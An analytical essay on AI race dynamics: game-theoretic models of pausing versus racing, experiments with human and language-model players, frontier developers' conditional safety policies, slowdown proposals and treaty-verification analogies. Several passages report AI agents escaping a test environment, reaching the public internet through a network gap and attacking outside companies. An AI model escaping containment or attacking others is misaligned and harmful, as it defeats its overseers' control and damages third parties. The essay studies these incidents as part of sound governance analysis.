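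*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) examines unequal rivals more directly. It models two states that choose whether to pause work on superintelligence or race toward it with a 15% risk of catastrophe. The outcome depends on the gap between the states, the advantage of winning, the harm from losing control, and how unsure they are that anyone can build it. In some cases each state pauses whatever the other does, in others both race, and in others each would pause if it could trust the other to do the same. These results resemble Fudenberg and Koh's.

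Roussel and colleagues also find cases in which the leader pauses and the weaker state races. The leader fears a catastrophe and expects to stay ahead, while the weaker state sees a chance to overtake it. A conditional promise by the leader would have little effect here. The leader could threaten to resume if the weaker state kept racing, but the threat would not be credible because the leader prefers to pause even then. The weaker state would need another reason to stop, such as a smaller prize for winning or a share in the leader's gains.

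Restraint can be harder with more than two firms. Dasdan, summarizing Schelling, notes that if the gain from defecting is fixed and each party bears only its share of the harm, the temptation to defect grows with the number of parties. The effect is weaker when a disaster would ruin every firm, because no firm could then shift the harm onto the others. In the companion model of *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh extend one of their results to any number of firms. They find that the firms will not race past a certain point, because each knows that the rest will follow when it stops. The argument holds only if every firm immediately sees when any other stops.

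### Progress that rivals cannot see

AI companies use new models internally before they release them, so rivals may not know how far they have come. Fudenberg and Koh add this to their model by hiding each firm's progress for a fixed time *L*, until deployment. Only deployed models earn profits or create danger. If a firm secretly speeds up, its rival finds out when the first faster model is released. The rival then starts racing too, but needs another *L* to bring its own faster models to market. During that second period the cheater's market lead keeps growing, and afterward the rival can't close it.

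The same example shows how long the lag can be. Measure time from the release of the cheater's first faster model, and keep the hazard constant at 0.9. For a period of length *L*, the cheater's profit grows at a rate of 1.5 while its rival's deployed models still advance at the agreed pace. Subtracting this growth from the discount rate and adding the hazard gives 3 − 1.5 + 0.9 = 2.4. After that both firms race, and the corresponding figure is 2.9. Secret racing is therefore worth

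*B*(*L*) = (1 − e^(−2.4*L*))/2.4 + e^(−2.4*L*)/2.9.

*B*(*L*) rises from 0.345 with no lag, the value of an open race, towards 0.417 with a very long lag, the value of racing against a rival that never responds. Pacing lasts only if *B*(*L*) is no higher than 0.400. It reaches that level when e^(−2.4*L*) ≈ 0.232, so *L* ≈ 0.61. If progress stays hidden for longer than that, each firm does better by cheating.

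The longest lag that restraint can survive depends heavily on the danger. Repeating the calculation for other constant hazards gives the following limits.

| Hazard | Longest lag at which pacing can last |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | None |
| 0.6 | 0.09 |
| 0.7 | 0.20 |
| 0.8 | 0.35 |
| 0.9 | 0.61 |
| 1.0 or more | Any lag |

Visibility can therefore sustain restraint when the danger is only moderately high. At a hazard of 0.6, the firms would have to see each other's progress about seven times as quickly as at 0.9. A firm would not want to race at a hazard above 1.0, even if its rival never noticed. Visibility doesn't help below 0.5, because the firms prefer to race.

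The lags in this example cannot be converted into months. If one unit were a year, a lag of 0.61 would be about seven months, but *r* = 3 would then mean, implausibly, that a firm values a dollar of profit a year from now at five cents today. It is more useful to read the lag in terms of profit. By the time the rival's response reaches the market, the cheater's profit is about 84% higher than under pacing. The lag is too long if it lets a firm build an advantage of that size in secret.

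In this version, racing together remains an equilibrium however great the hazard and however long the lag, so even in a very dangerous race the firms have to coordinate their slowdown. Hidden models are also harmless in this version, but the OpenAI agents that broke out in 2026 did so during internal testing. If internal models are dangerous, a firm racing in secret takes on risk before it earns anything, which might discourage it, but the danger would also begin before anyone outside could respond. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside the companies could shorten the lag.

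### When faster news makes things worse

A firm may also doubt that its rival would ever stop. *Racing to Ruin* deals with this in a model where stopping is permanent and news of it arrives after a random delay. If the average delay is too long, racing until disaster becomes an equilibrium, because a firm that stops first may wait too long for its rival to follow.

Fudenberg and Koh then assume that the rival might be one that never stops. When a firm trusts its rival very little, every equilibrium ends in disaster. At an intermediate level of trust, either stopping together or racing can last. With more trust, a firm is willing to stop first and rely on the other to follow.

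Faster news does not always help at the intermediate level. In one example, each firm sees only an 8% chance that its rival is willing to stop. Stopping together is still an equilibrium when news takes longer than about 2.3 time units to arrive on average. When the average delay is shorter, each firm loses little by waiting to see the other stop first, so both keep going. Cooperation becomes possible again only when the delay falls below about 0.56, which is short enough for a firm to stop first without losing too much.

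This adds to the case for a trigger based on signatures and a common date rather than on seeing the other side stop. Even then, a doubtful signatory could let the date pass and watch what the others do.

### Whether shared ruin deters anyone

In these models, firms hold back because a disaster would ruin them too. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reaches the opposite conclusion. In Tan's model, two players decide when to deploy a powerful AI system, the first to succeed takes nearly everything, and a catastrophe would hit both equally. The harm from a catastrophe therefore cancels out when a player compares deploying first with letting its rival do so. Greater danger deters neither player and makes the race worse, because it widens the range of conditions in which players deploy even though they expect a net loss. Tan calls this range the suicide region.

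The two results differ mainly because they make different assumptions about whether a rival will respond to restraint. Tan assumes that the race is already under way and that the rival will press ahead in any case, so waiting cannot prevent the disaster. Similarly, in the table above, a firm whose rival races faces a hazard of 0.9 whether it paces or races itself. Fudenberg and Koh's firms can restrain themselves because one firm's restraint affects what the other does. A conditional promise tries to create that response, but a rival might still press ahead if the winner would take everything. Tan proposes making developers liable for unsafe deployment and having the winner share its gains.

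Fudenberg and Koh also make the generous assumption that both firms know the hazard and agree on it. If they disagree, whether a mutual promise holds depends on the more optimistic firm's estimate. Suppose one developer believes the hazard is 0.9 and the other believes it is 0.4. The second expects a payoff of 0.417 from racing and 0.400 from pacing, so it will break away even if the first has judged the danger correctly.

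Roussel and colleagues likewise stress that perceived danger drives decisions, and they argue that this perception is rising. Their evidence includes a 2023 open letter with more than 30,000 signatures and a poll that year in which 43% of respondents were at least somewhat concerned that AI might cause human extinction. Public worry can put pressure on governments, but it is weaker evidence of how dangerous AI seems to the few executives and officials who decide how fast to go.

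### Races played by people

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, had people play a race for money. They recruited participants online, paired them as rival companies and analyzed the choices of 338 participants. In each round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe development. Safe moved a company forward one step, and Unsafe moved it one and a half. Unsafe also paid more in every round. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each one. The player in front at the end won 100 points, and tied players split the prize.

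Unsafe choices built up a risk that applied only to players who won or tied. A winner who had always chosen Unsafe had a 10%, 60% or 90% chance of losing all earnings from the race, depending on the group, and one who had chosen it half the time faced half that risk. Two players who always chose Safe would earn about 59 points each on average. If both always chose Unsafe, they would each average about 61 points in the 10% group, 27 in the 60% group and 7 in the 90% group.

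The researchers predicted that people would choose Unsafe less often at 90% than at 60%, and that their general attitude to risk would matter, but neither prediction held up. One possible reason is that the payoffs strongly tempted every group to edge ahead. In a nine-round race against a rival that always played Safe, a single Unsafe choice was enough to win the whole prize, with at most a 10% risk of losing it.

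The opponent's last choice mattered more. When the players were level and a participant had just chosen Safe, the odds of switching to Unsafe were almost twice as high if the opponent had just chosen Unsafe. Participants who began with Unsafe also tended to choose it more often later. The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests, because the basic effect of race position was statistically significant in only one of the two most detailed analyses. Fernández Domingos and Han looked for all these patterns after their original predictions failed, and they warn against interpreting them as causal.

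Many participants seem to have behaved conditionally without any promise, answering Safe with Safe and Unsafe with Unsafe. This makes the opening moves important and favors a trigger that binds everyone at the same moment. The experiment did not test such a trigger because players had no way to commit themselves. Reckless winners could also lose only their own earnings, not their rivals', so the results do not show whether the risk of shared ruin would have restrained people.

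### Races played by language models

Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, gave the same game to seven AI language models and compared them with the human players. Over the first five rounds, people chose Unsafe 56% of the time. The models' rates ranged from 17% for GPT-5-nano to 83% for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, with Claude Sonnet 5 at 22% and Claude Opus 5 at 33%. Individual people differed widely, but most models stuck to a narrow range of behavior.

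It isn't clear that the models were responding to the incentives. When the researchers tested how well a much smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, understood the game, it recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but calculated expected payoffs correctly only 17% of the time. In another test, its choices depended on which arbitrary letter stood for Safe. Stronger models may understand the game far better, so they may not make the same errors.

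In races with three to five players, restraint did not depend in any simple way on the number of players or their position. GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 33% of the time when it was last and 20% when it was leading. When its instructions described a company executive who liked taking risks, it instead chose Unsafe more often when leading.

A game with shared losses produced more restraint, but the restraint was oddly rigid. Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, had five models play 3,950 games in groups of six. Each player began with 40 units and could pay 0, 2 or 4 into a common pool in each of ten rounds. If the pool fell short of 120 units, everyone lost their remaining money with a probability that varied from 0 to 100%. A fair share was 20 units, so paying it made sense for the group only if that probability was above 50%.

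Four of the five models paid roughly the fair share at every positive level of risk. Four also paid when there was no risk and paying could only lose them money. Earlier research found that human groups reached the target mostly when the risk was high. When Huynh and colleagues placed a model with scripted partners that never paid, which put the target out of reach, every model still paid something. The models seem to share equally by default rather than cooperate conditionally, and a rival could exploit this.

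In the mixed groups, when most players contributed exactly their fair share, one player that stopped contributing in the last round could make the group miss the target. Groups that had contributed a little extra still met it. A limit on AI deployment that is safe only if every developer complies perfectly would be similarly fragile, so its drafters would do well to leave a margin.

Role-playing exercises are less controlled than these experiments but include governments, secrets and negotiated agreements. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on 43 sessions of Intelligence Rising, a game in which people play the United States, China and leading AI companies. The companies usually ended up racing each other. Players running companies stressed safety when they spoke to governments but often gave it low priority in private.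 Cooperation was difficult and usually happened only when a government imposed it.

Deception and the theft of AI models and technical secrets were common even after players had agreed to slow down. These findings come from three facilitators' recollections, not counts of what happened, and the rules of the game may have encouraged some of the behavior. Yet good outcomes almost always required coordination between players who had strong reasons to compete.

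## Conditions in AI developers' safety policies and slowdown proposals

Unlike the players in those experiments, frontier developers can put promises in writing, and several have included conditions about their rivals in their safety policies. Most of these conditions are escape clauses, which let a company relax precautions it already takes if a rival does not take similar care. Germany's condition worked the other way, since its cuts would begin only once the other states were bound. The joint slowdowns that company staff and executives proposed in 2026 are closer to Germany's commitment, because in most of them restraint starts only when several developers accept it.

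### Permission to loosen

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets rules for models with dangerous abilities in three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model that reaches the "High" level in any of them must have adequate safeguards before OpenAI deploys it. At the "Critical" level, OpenAI also needs safeguards during development.

Under OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company "may adjust" its requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the risk had changed, announce the adjustment, and check that the adjustment did not meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards "at a level more protective", presumably meaning more protective than the other developer's.

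Because OpenAI has to stay more protective than the rival, the clause should not lead companies to keep loosening their safeguards in response to each other. If two companies had the same clause and one dropped its safeguards, the other could come down close to that level but not below it, so the first would gain no new excuse to loosen further. However, the least careful developer would still determine how far all the others could loosen. The check on overall risk may also be weaker than it sounds, because once one dangerous model is available, a second may add little to the total. A company could then loosen its safeguards a good deal and still pass its own test. Fortune (2025) reports that critics of the update singled out this clause.

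According to Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework, after its Astra model came close to the Critical level for cybersecurity. On September 1 the company was still applying the existing framework, under which it rated Astra as its first Critical model (OpenAI, *Path to Astra*). Four weeks later, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to document the safety of any frontier run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) before continuing it. OpenAI was still working on a framework to codify this requirement.

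It is not clear whether the new version will keep the competitor clause, which lets the company lower its requirements because of what a rival has done. That clause would be hard to reconcile with a rule that training must stop until the company has made a case for its safety.

Google DeepMind attached a looser condition than OpenAI's to the 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework. It wrote that its adoption of the framework's protocols may depend on whether other organizations in the field adopt similar ones, but it did not specify which organizations count or how many are enough. OpenAI describes the event that would release it from its commitments and the steps it would take first.

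### Anthropic withdraws an unconditional promise

Anthropic previously made a firmer promise in its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of voluntary rules for catastrophic risks first published in September 2023. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the early versions paired levels of capability with required safeguards, and that Anthropic committed to pausing if it could not provide them. The promise applied whether or not other developers did the same. Anthropic completely rewrote the policy on February 24, 2026, and removed the promise.

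Anthropic's current *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives the company's reason, which is that the danger to society depends on what all developers do together. If one developer stopped to work on safety while others carried on without strong safeguards, the policy argues, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the one that stopped would lose its ability to do safety research. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time magazine that it did not make sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead", in remarks that PC Gamer reprints.

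The argument has theoretical support. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm that slows down alone can fall behind without becoming any safer.

Anthropic now separates what it will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. For models that could replace the rare specialists needed to design new biological weapons, it promises protections at least as strong as the ones it already uses for less capable models. Its recommendation for the industry is stricter. Each developer should be able to argue convincingly that even well-funded attackers could not use or steal a model to cause a catastrophe. This would probably require security at about the fourth of five levels on a scale from the research institute RAND. Anthropic writes that it cannot commit to following such recommendations unilaterally.

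The recommendations also give developers a reason to act together. At the highest level of capability, security has to withstand the strongest attackers outside a credible industry-wide regime. Developers inside the regime would not have to secure their models against one another. An agreement would therefore lower its members' security costs, and the savings would grow as more of the dangerous rivals joined.

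In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi writes that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely concluded it had broken its word. Some of them now consider any AI company's safety promises worthless, and many expect Anthropic to make some effort on safety but nothing that would interfere much with its business. The blogger asks why anyone else should make such a commitment if Anthropic cannot. In a follow-up post, thezvi adds that many people had relied on the old promises when making important decisions.

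Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy, and earlier versions warned that it might lower its requirements if another developer went ahead without similar safeguards. Its defenders can therefore argue that the promise was never absolute. Critics answer that if Anthropic wanted its pledge to depend on other companies' pledges, it could have written that into the policy, and that readers reasonably took the old text as a promise to stop.

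The critics seem to have the better case, because Anthropic concedes that the situation it fears, in which it pauses while careless rivals press on, "has not yet arisen". Anthropic says only that it looks likely enough to prepare for. An escape clause would have kept the promise in place until a rival actually went ahead, but Anthropic gave up the promise because of a forecast. Doing this early and openly has some merit, since a company that waits until a rival has overtaken it will have to decide in a hurry. But anyone asked to rely on an AI developer's conditional commitment will remember that the developer can change the conditions before they are tested.

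### What Anthropic promises now

The current version of the policy, in force since July 8, 2026, has an appendix of commitments that depend on competitors. The two that could require a delay concern "highly capable" models. Roughly, these are models that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or that have helped double the pace of AI progress.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
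|---|---|
| It has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close | To delay development and deployment until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that argument | To match or exceed those competitors' overall reduction of risk, delaying as long as necessary |
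| A competitor has a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying anything |

Anthropic's promise to wait applies only while the company is ahead. Restraint works similarly in Fudenberg and Koh's model, where the leader waits at the safety level for the firm behind. In the model, however, both firms continue at a safe pace once the second catches up, while Anthropic's promise ends at that point.

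Anthropic's promise to match its competitors if they all have strong safety measures is the closest any of these policies comes to a trigger. But because every relevant competitor must qualify, a single careless company leaves Anthropic unbound. If Anthropic and two of the other three leading developers had excellent safeguards and the fourth had none, Anthropic would have no duty under this promise to match the two careful companies.

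The condition also depends on what competitors do, whereas Germany's depended on a treaty taking effect. If every developer adopted Anthropic's wording, they could all keep their promises with either strong safeguards or weak ones, each waiting for the rest. Kalai and colleagues' remedy would be to make each developer's duty depend on the others having signed the same text.

Anthropic also decides for itself whether the evidence is strong enough. It admits that it will often lack the information to tell whether a situation applies and will have to use its best judgment. Germany had no such discretion, because anyone could find out that the CFE treaty had entered into force on November 9, 1992.

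The appendix leaves out the case that Anthropic gave as its reason for rewriting the policy, a close race in which at least one competitor is careless, so no commitment to delay applies there. The company writes that it would "strongly consider" pausing even in cases the appendix does not cover. Its April 2026 revision also made explicit that it remains free to pause whenever it sees fit (Anthropic 2026). Any company already has that freedom, however, and rivals can't rely on it as they could on a commitment to pause.

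Anthropic has even changed its definition of a highly capable model, revising the underlying threshold in April and again in July. It acknowledges that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". Under the July revision, the threshold is not crossed if AI tools are merely keeping overall progress steady, even if progress would have been dramatically slower without them. There may be good technical reasons for these changes, but the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy can propose them, and the company's board can approve them after consulting an oversight trust. Because Anthropic can redefine the event that triggers its commitment, it has more control over that event than Germany had through its vote on ratification.

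### Proposals to slow down together

The idea that certain conditions should trigger a pause in AI development predates the debate of 2026. In *Coordinated Pausing* (2023), Alaga and Schuett proposed that developers test their models for dangerous abilities and pause the work that led to any model that failed. The developer would notify the others, which would pause related work until everyone had adequate precautions. The paper describes several ways to organize this, including voluntary pauses under public pressure, an agreement among companies, a single auditor for all of them, and a legal duty to pause.

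In the version with an agreement, the companies would sign beforehand, but none would have to stop until a test somewhere revealed something alarming. Signing is easier because the companies don't have to give up anything immediately. But the arrangement also gives each company a reason not to test its own models too thoroughly for dangerous abilities.

Under a May 2026 proposal, individual researchers would have stopped work once enough of their colleagues at each company had signed up. Separate counts for each company matter because a single total might be reached almost entirely by one firm's staff, whose stoppage would then help its competitors. In June, Anthropic called for a joint pause that the participants could verify.

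The employees' July letter asks for the tools needed to slow down, but it doesn't promise a slowdown or specify what would trigger one. The letter's website, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), lists Amodei among the signatories, along with OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, Meta AI's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, and Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer, Jasjeet Sekhon. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote in a comment that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally".

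John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, gave a more strategic reason for signing. He thought the letter would help establish "common knowledge" that coordination might be needed, and he wanted the companies to start designing ways to coordinate before the government became involved. Something is common knowledge if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. Common knowledge can help a great deal in an assurance game. A public list of rivals' senior scientists is some evidence that those scientists would also prefer joint restraint. It is weaker evidence of what the companies prefer, since all the comments on the site are personal.

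In September, Amodei went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), giving two reasons for changing his mind about speed. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. The second was his alarm at the incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked outside companies. He worried that within six to 12 months, a more capable group of agents that behaved just as badly could take over a large share of the internet's computers and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

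Amodei proposed three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators ongoing access to its work, similar to an employee's. Anthropic committed itself to this immediately and asked governments to require the same of others.
2. Frontier companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked AI progress. Amodei thought that some of this would need government support for legal reasons.
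3. The United States and other democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, as far as they can verify compliance.

Amodei's steps increase in difficulty and in the number of parties that must agree, but he didn't design them so that each agreement triggers the next. He writes that they need not happen strictly in order, and he does not promise that Anthropic will slow down by a stated amount if particular companies agree to do the same. His only firm commitment concerns access for evaluators and is unconditional, while the slowdown remains a proposal. Genscher, by contrast, committed Germany to a firm number and stated only an expectation about everyone else.

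In November Amodei published a sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which moves the main burden from agreements among companies to legislation. He reports that Anthropic has taken some first steps toward following his proposed rules voluntarily. But he rejects stopping or pausing AI development as "both infeasible and undesirable". His reasons are that authoritarian states might build the technology first, that the benefits are large, and that he believes companies can build it safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe otherwise, which is a conditional commitment of a sort, although its trigger is a change of mind inside the company.

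### What Altman, Hassabis and Musk have endorsed

In September 2026 Altman, Hassabis and Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX owns xAI, backed Amodei's call for a slowdown, as Axios later reported. Amodei had written that pacing does not mean halting training, so they were supporting slower progress with continued development. Their support did not in itself commit any of them to a particular limit.

Hassabis had given the clearest condition eight months earlier in Davos, where he said he would support a pause only if every competitor paused too. This is a demanding participation threshold because any one competitor could prevent the pause. Even if it were met, Hassabis would only be advocating a pause, and Google's leadership would still have to agree.

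Altman has said more than the other two, and his position has developed over several months. Siddiqui (2026) reports in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that at a staff meeting in September he discussed coordinating a voluntary safety pause with rival companies. In his reply to the calls for pacing, he supported safety evaluations, independent auditors and shared standards, and said that pacing did not mean stopping innovation. Kanchwala notes in *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'* that he also warned against concentrating power over AI in a few hands.

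OpenAI's policy papers from the same period combine unilateral and collective elements. In September OpenAI wrote that it would slow development "when necessary", but that individual companies' work would not be enough and developers needed shared standards for when to slow or stop. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* proposed combining collective action among the companies with government measures that change their incentives, and promised concrete proposals for pacing "soon". According to The Information's *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem*, Altman also took his staff through three proposals that the industry had discussed. The Information expected OpenAI to find out how hard it would be to get every frontier developer to agree on one.

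Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published the most specific version so far on November 30, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want the companies to agree on limits to how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. The limits could rise as safety methods improve and people's own abilities grow, but a developer would have to show that it had enough safeguards before crossing each threshold. Altman and Brockman argue that the companies must follow the same rules so that cautious ones are not left behind.

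A joint limit needs a common unit, as the CFE negotiators found when they had to define a tank. OpenAI suggests perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, and calls it the "closest approximation of model IQ". Pachocki had proposed it a week earlier and published OpenAI's scores.

Developers can easily calculate perplexity and use it to compare models over time, but it doesn't measure danger directly. A company might make a model much better at breaking into computers without making it much better at predicting ordinary text, and the model would then stay within a limit meant to restrict it. The proposal seems to partly account for this, because OpenAI wants the first threshold to depend on whether people can still monitor what models do.

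Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that OpenAI does not propose a level for the first limit, name anyone to check compliance or describe what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Germany's pledge also lacked inspectors and penalties, but it included a number, so other governments could tell whether Germany was keeping its word. Without a number, a rival that wanted to accept OpenAI's offer would not know what limit it was agreeing to.

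### Pauses that waited for nobody

In August 2026, while executives were discussing a joint slowdown, OpenAI paused part of its frontier training on its own. It did this after the unreleased model escaped from its test environment, and it also moved resources to safety, according to *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026). Its new monitoring required about 20% more computing power. Anthropic saw no need to pause, according to *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (Constantin, 2026).

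OpenAI paused again in September. On September 20, an agent that was supposed to work with a stored copy of the web found a gap in the network restrictions and reached the public internet. OpenAI stopped that training run, then all other training and evaluation of its most capable models and any use of them with tools. According to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026), it would resume once it had confirmed that the gap was closed and tested the system further for weaknesses. OpenAI restarted work on October 1. Altman and Brockman later wrote that the pause had come "at a real competitive cost".

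Reuters reported that the company also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October, because it fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. These tests examine whether a model behaves as its developers intend. Shelving the model was a deployment limit in the strict sense. A successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November.

None of these decisions depended on what a competitor did. OpenAI's conditions for ending the September pause concerned its own repairs and tests. These decisions are evidence against the view that a developer can never reasonably stop alone, which is close to Anthropic's reason for withdrawing its pledge.

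The pauses were a fairly easy case, though, because each followed a specific failure in OpenAI's own systems. If one of its agents had attacked another company during a further training run, OpenAI would have faced most of the lawsuits and public anger, so it had a selfish reason to stop whatever its competitors did. The pauses were also short. The one in September lasted 11 days, and GPT-6.2 Astra followed about a month after the planned release of the model that OpenAI shelved. A company may be able to absorb a delay of a few weeks without losing many customers, but it would find it much harder to absorb the delay of a year or two that Amodei thinks could greatly reduce the risk.

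Outsiders also cannot easily tell how much of the restraint was due to caution. In September OpenAI was so short of computing power that it stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT plan, Siddiqui reports. A company gives up less by pausing a large training run when it has other urgent uses for the machines. There is no evidence that this was the motive, but the shortage makes the pauses a less certain guide to what OpenAI would do if it had computing power to spare.

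A condition seems unnecessary when the danger is a defect in a company's own system that the company can fix within weeks and would be blamed for ignoring. It matters more when the danger comes from the field's general progress, because a company that stops alone bears the whole burden and removes only part of the risk.

Amodei gives a different reason why conditions may be unnecessary. He argues that a careful company can lead others to follow its example, in what he calls a "race to the top". When new staff join Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. He writes that after a few of them have done so, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. The access for evaluators may be an example, because a White House accord has since recommended similar steps for the whole industry.

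The evidence for this mechanism is mostly Amodei's own account, and the mechanism probably works better for some kinds of restraint than others. A rival loses almost nothing by copying a testing method but much more by copying a pause, and in August Anthropic itself did not follow OpenAI's example. It may have been right not to, if its own systems had no comparable fault, but the episode shows that one company's pause does not automatically lead to another's.

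### Do the offers cost anything?

Critics object that AI executives can say they would slow down if everybody else did, get credit for being responsible, and carry on as before, confident that somebody will refuse. Siddiqui's headline compares OpenAI's assurances to a child's pinkie promise. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) describes the same behavior more sympathetically, as the response of people who see a race they cannot safely slow by themselves and who ask governments and rivals to restrain everyone.

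A developer's statements alone cannot show which description is right, because one that planned to race could make the same offer as one that preferred joint restraint. Observers learn more from actions that a developer planning to race would be reluctant to take. Letting outside evaluators watch the company's daily work is a fairly good example, because they might notice if it secretly sped up. Spending a fifth more on computing to monitor models is another, provided outsiders can confirm the figure.

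A precise offer is also less open to the charge of empty talk than a vague one. If a company publishes a text that binds it once four named rivals sign, those rivals can hold it to the offer by signing, and it must then give up what it promised. An executive's general support for pacing cannot be tested this way, because no signature would commit the company to anything. By this standard, Anthropic's promise to match its competitors is more credible than Hassabis' remark in Davos, and Genscher's statement is more credible than either.

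Other critics accept that the companies' proposals are sincere but object to their motives. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", the term for rules that serve the companies they are supposed to control. Amodei has heard this accusation before and mentions it in his September essay. He also writes there that a coordinated strategy would buy time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". This could support the critics' charge, since preserving the current commercial advantage would not help a company in third or fourth place.

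Amodei replies that Anthropic has often given up revenue, or a substantial part of its commercial lead, to act on its principles. He acknowledges a tension, because a leading company has more influence over the others but also speeds up the whole field. Anthropic's policy offers a better answer than his general claim. The company promises to delay while it is clearly in front, which would use up its lead for the sake of safety and let competitors catch up. A company that aimed only to stay ahead would be unlikely to promise this. However, the promise has not yet caused Anthropic any loss that outsiders can measure, and it applies only if the company judges its own lead to be significant.

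Whether a slowdown protects the leaders also depends on what it limits. If every developer had to improve its models at the same reduced rate, as Amodei's proposed limits on the pace of progress might require, the leader would stay ahead. OpenAI's thresholds would work more like a common ceiling, which lets weaker developers catch up while the leader waits for permission to continue. A company with a weaker model therefore has more reason to accept a ceiling than a speed limit, unless only the largest companies can afford to prove that their safeguards are good enough.

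## Checking that other developers have kept their side

A developer that has promised restraint if its rivals accept the same limit needs to know whether they have signed, because their signatures start its own obligation. After that, it needs to know whether they are complying. Signatures are easy to check. The CFE states, for example, could ask the Dutch government which ratifications it had received. Checking compliance took far more work, and by 1997 they had carried out about 3,000 inspections, according to Zellner and Dunay.

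### Counting tanks

When the CFE states signed the treaty, they told each other what weapons they had, but they could not send inspectors until they began to apply the whole treaty 20 months later. In the meantime, Western governments disputed Soviet figures that they had no right under the treaty to go and check.

The number of inspections a state had to accept depended on how many regiments, air wings, storage areas and similar units and sites it declared. The committee report that FAS holds gives the quotas.

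| Period | Inspections, as a share of declared units and sites |
|---|---|
| First 120 days after entry into force | 20% |
| Each of the next three years, while states cut their weapons | 10% |
| The 120 days after that | 20% |
| Every later year | 15% |

If inspectors chose sites at random and always noticed a violation, a state that hid extra tanks at one declared site had a 20% chance of being caught in the first 120 days. The chance rose to about 53% by the end of the second 120-day period. A state that hid tanks at five sites had a 67% chance of being caught in the first period. Inspectors could therefore visit a fraction of the sites and still deter cheating on a scale that would matter in a war.

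Inspectors also watched states destroy or convert their surplus weapons. No state could refuse these visits, which did not count toward its quota. By 1997 the parties had eliminated 58,000 weapons.

The rules were weaker for places that a state had not declared. Other states could ask to inspect them, but such requests could make up only 15% of the quota at first and 23% later. The state could refuse if it gave "all reasonable assurance" that the place held no weapons limited by the treaty. Land-based naval units came under this weaker rule, so when the Soviet government reassigned army units to the navy, it also made them harder to inspect. Inspectors had no rights beyond the Urals, where the Soviet army had moved much of its equipment. Governments could fill some of these gaps with satellites, and the treaty barred states from hiding weapons from the satellites.

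Tanks suited this system because they are large, need crews and depots, and take time to build. A tank cut up in front of inspectors also stays destroyed. Soldiers are harder to count, which is one reason the earlier Vienna talks failed. In December 1985 the Western governments proposed to set aside the argument over Warsaw Pact troop numbers, make small American and Soviet cuts, and use intensive monitoring to establish the true figures. The Warsaw Pact refused, saying that such small cuts did not justify such intrusive inspections. AI developers might likewise object to opening their offices to outsiders in return for a short delay by their rivals.

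An AI model is a file, so it has none of the features that made tanks easy to count. A company that deletes one copy in front of an inspector may have another, and a much more capable model may take up no more space than the one before it.

### How a release limit can move the race indoors

If a developer breaks a limit on public release, its rivals find out almost at once because they can use the new model themselves. When a company publishes a model's weights, outsiders can test it without the company's help. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, assessed models from DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen models with no company involvement, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*.

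Rivals cannot easily see how a company uses an unreleased model, what it is training or how capable its best model is. Suppose developers A and B agree only to withhold any model above a certain level of capability. Competition could then continue inside the companies:

1. A finishes a model above the limit and withholds it, as it promised.
2. The chips that would have run the model for customers are now free, so A uses them for research.
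3. A's staff use the withheld model to write code and run experiments for its successor.
4. B cannot see whether A is doing this but knows that it could. B does the same, for fear of being far behind when the limit ends.
5. Both companies' best models pull further ahead of anything the public has seen. When the limit ends or one company breaks it, much stronger models come out at once.

Both developers can keep their promises throughout, and each may still end up with a more dangerous model than it would have had otherwise.

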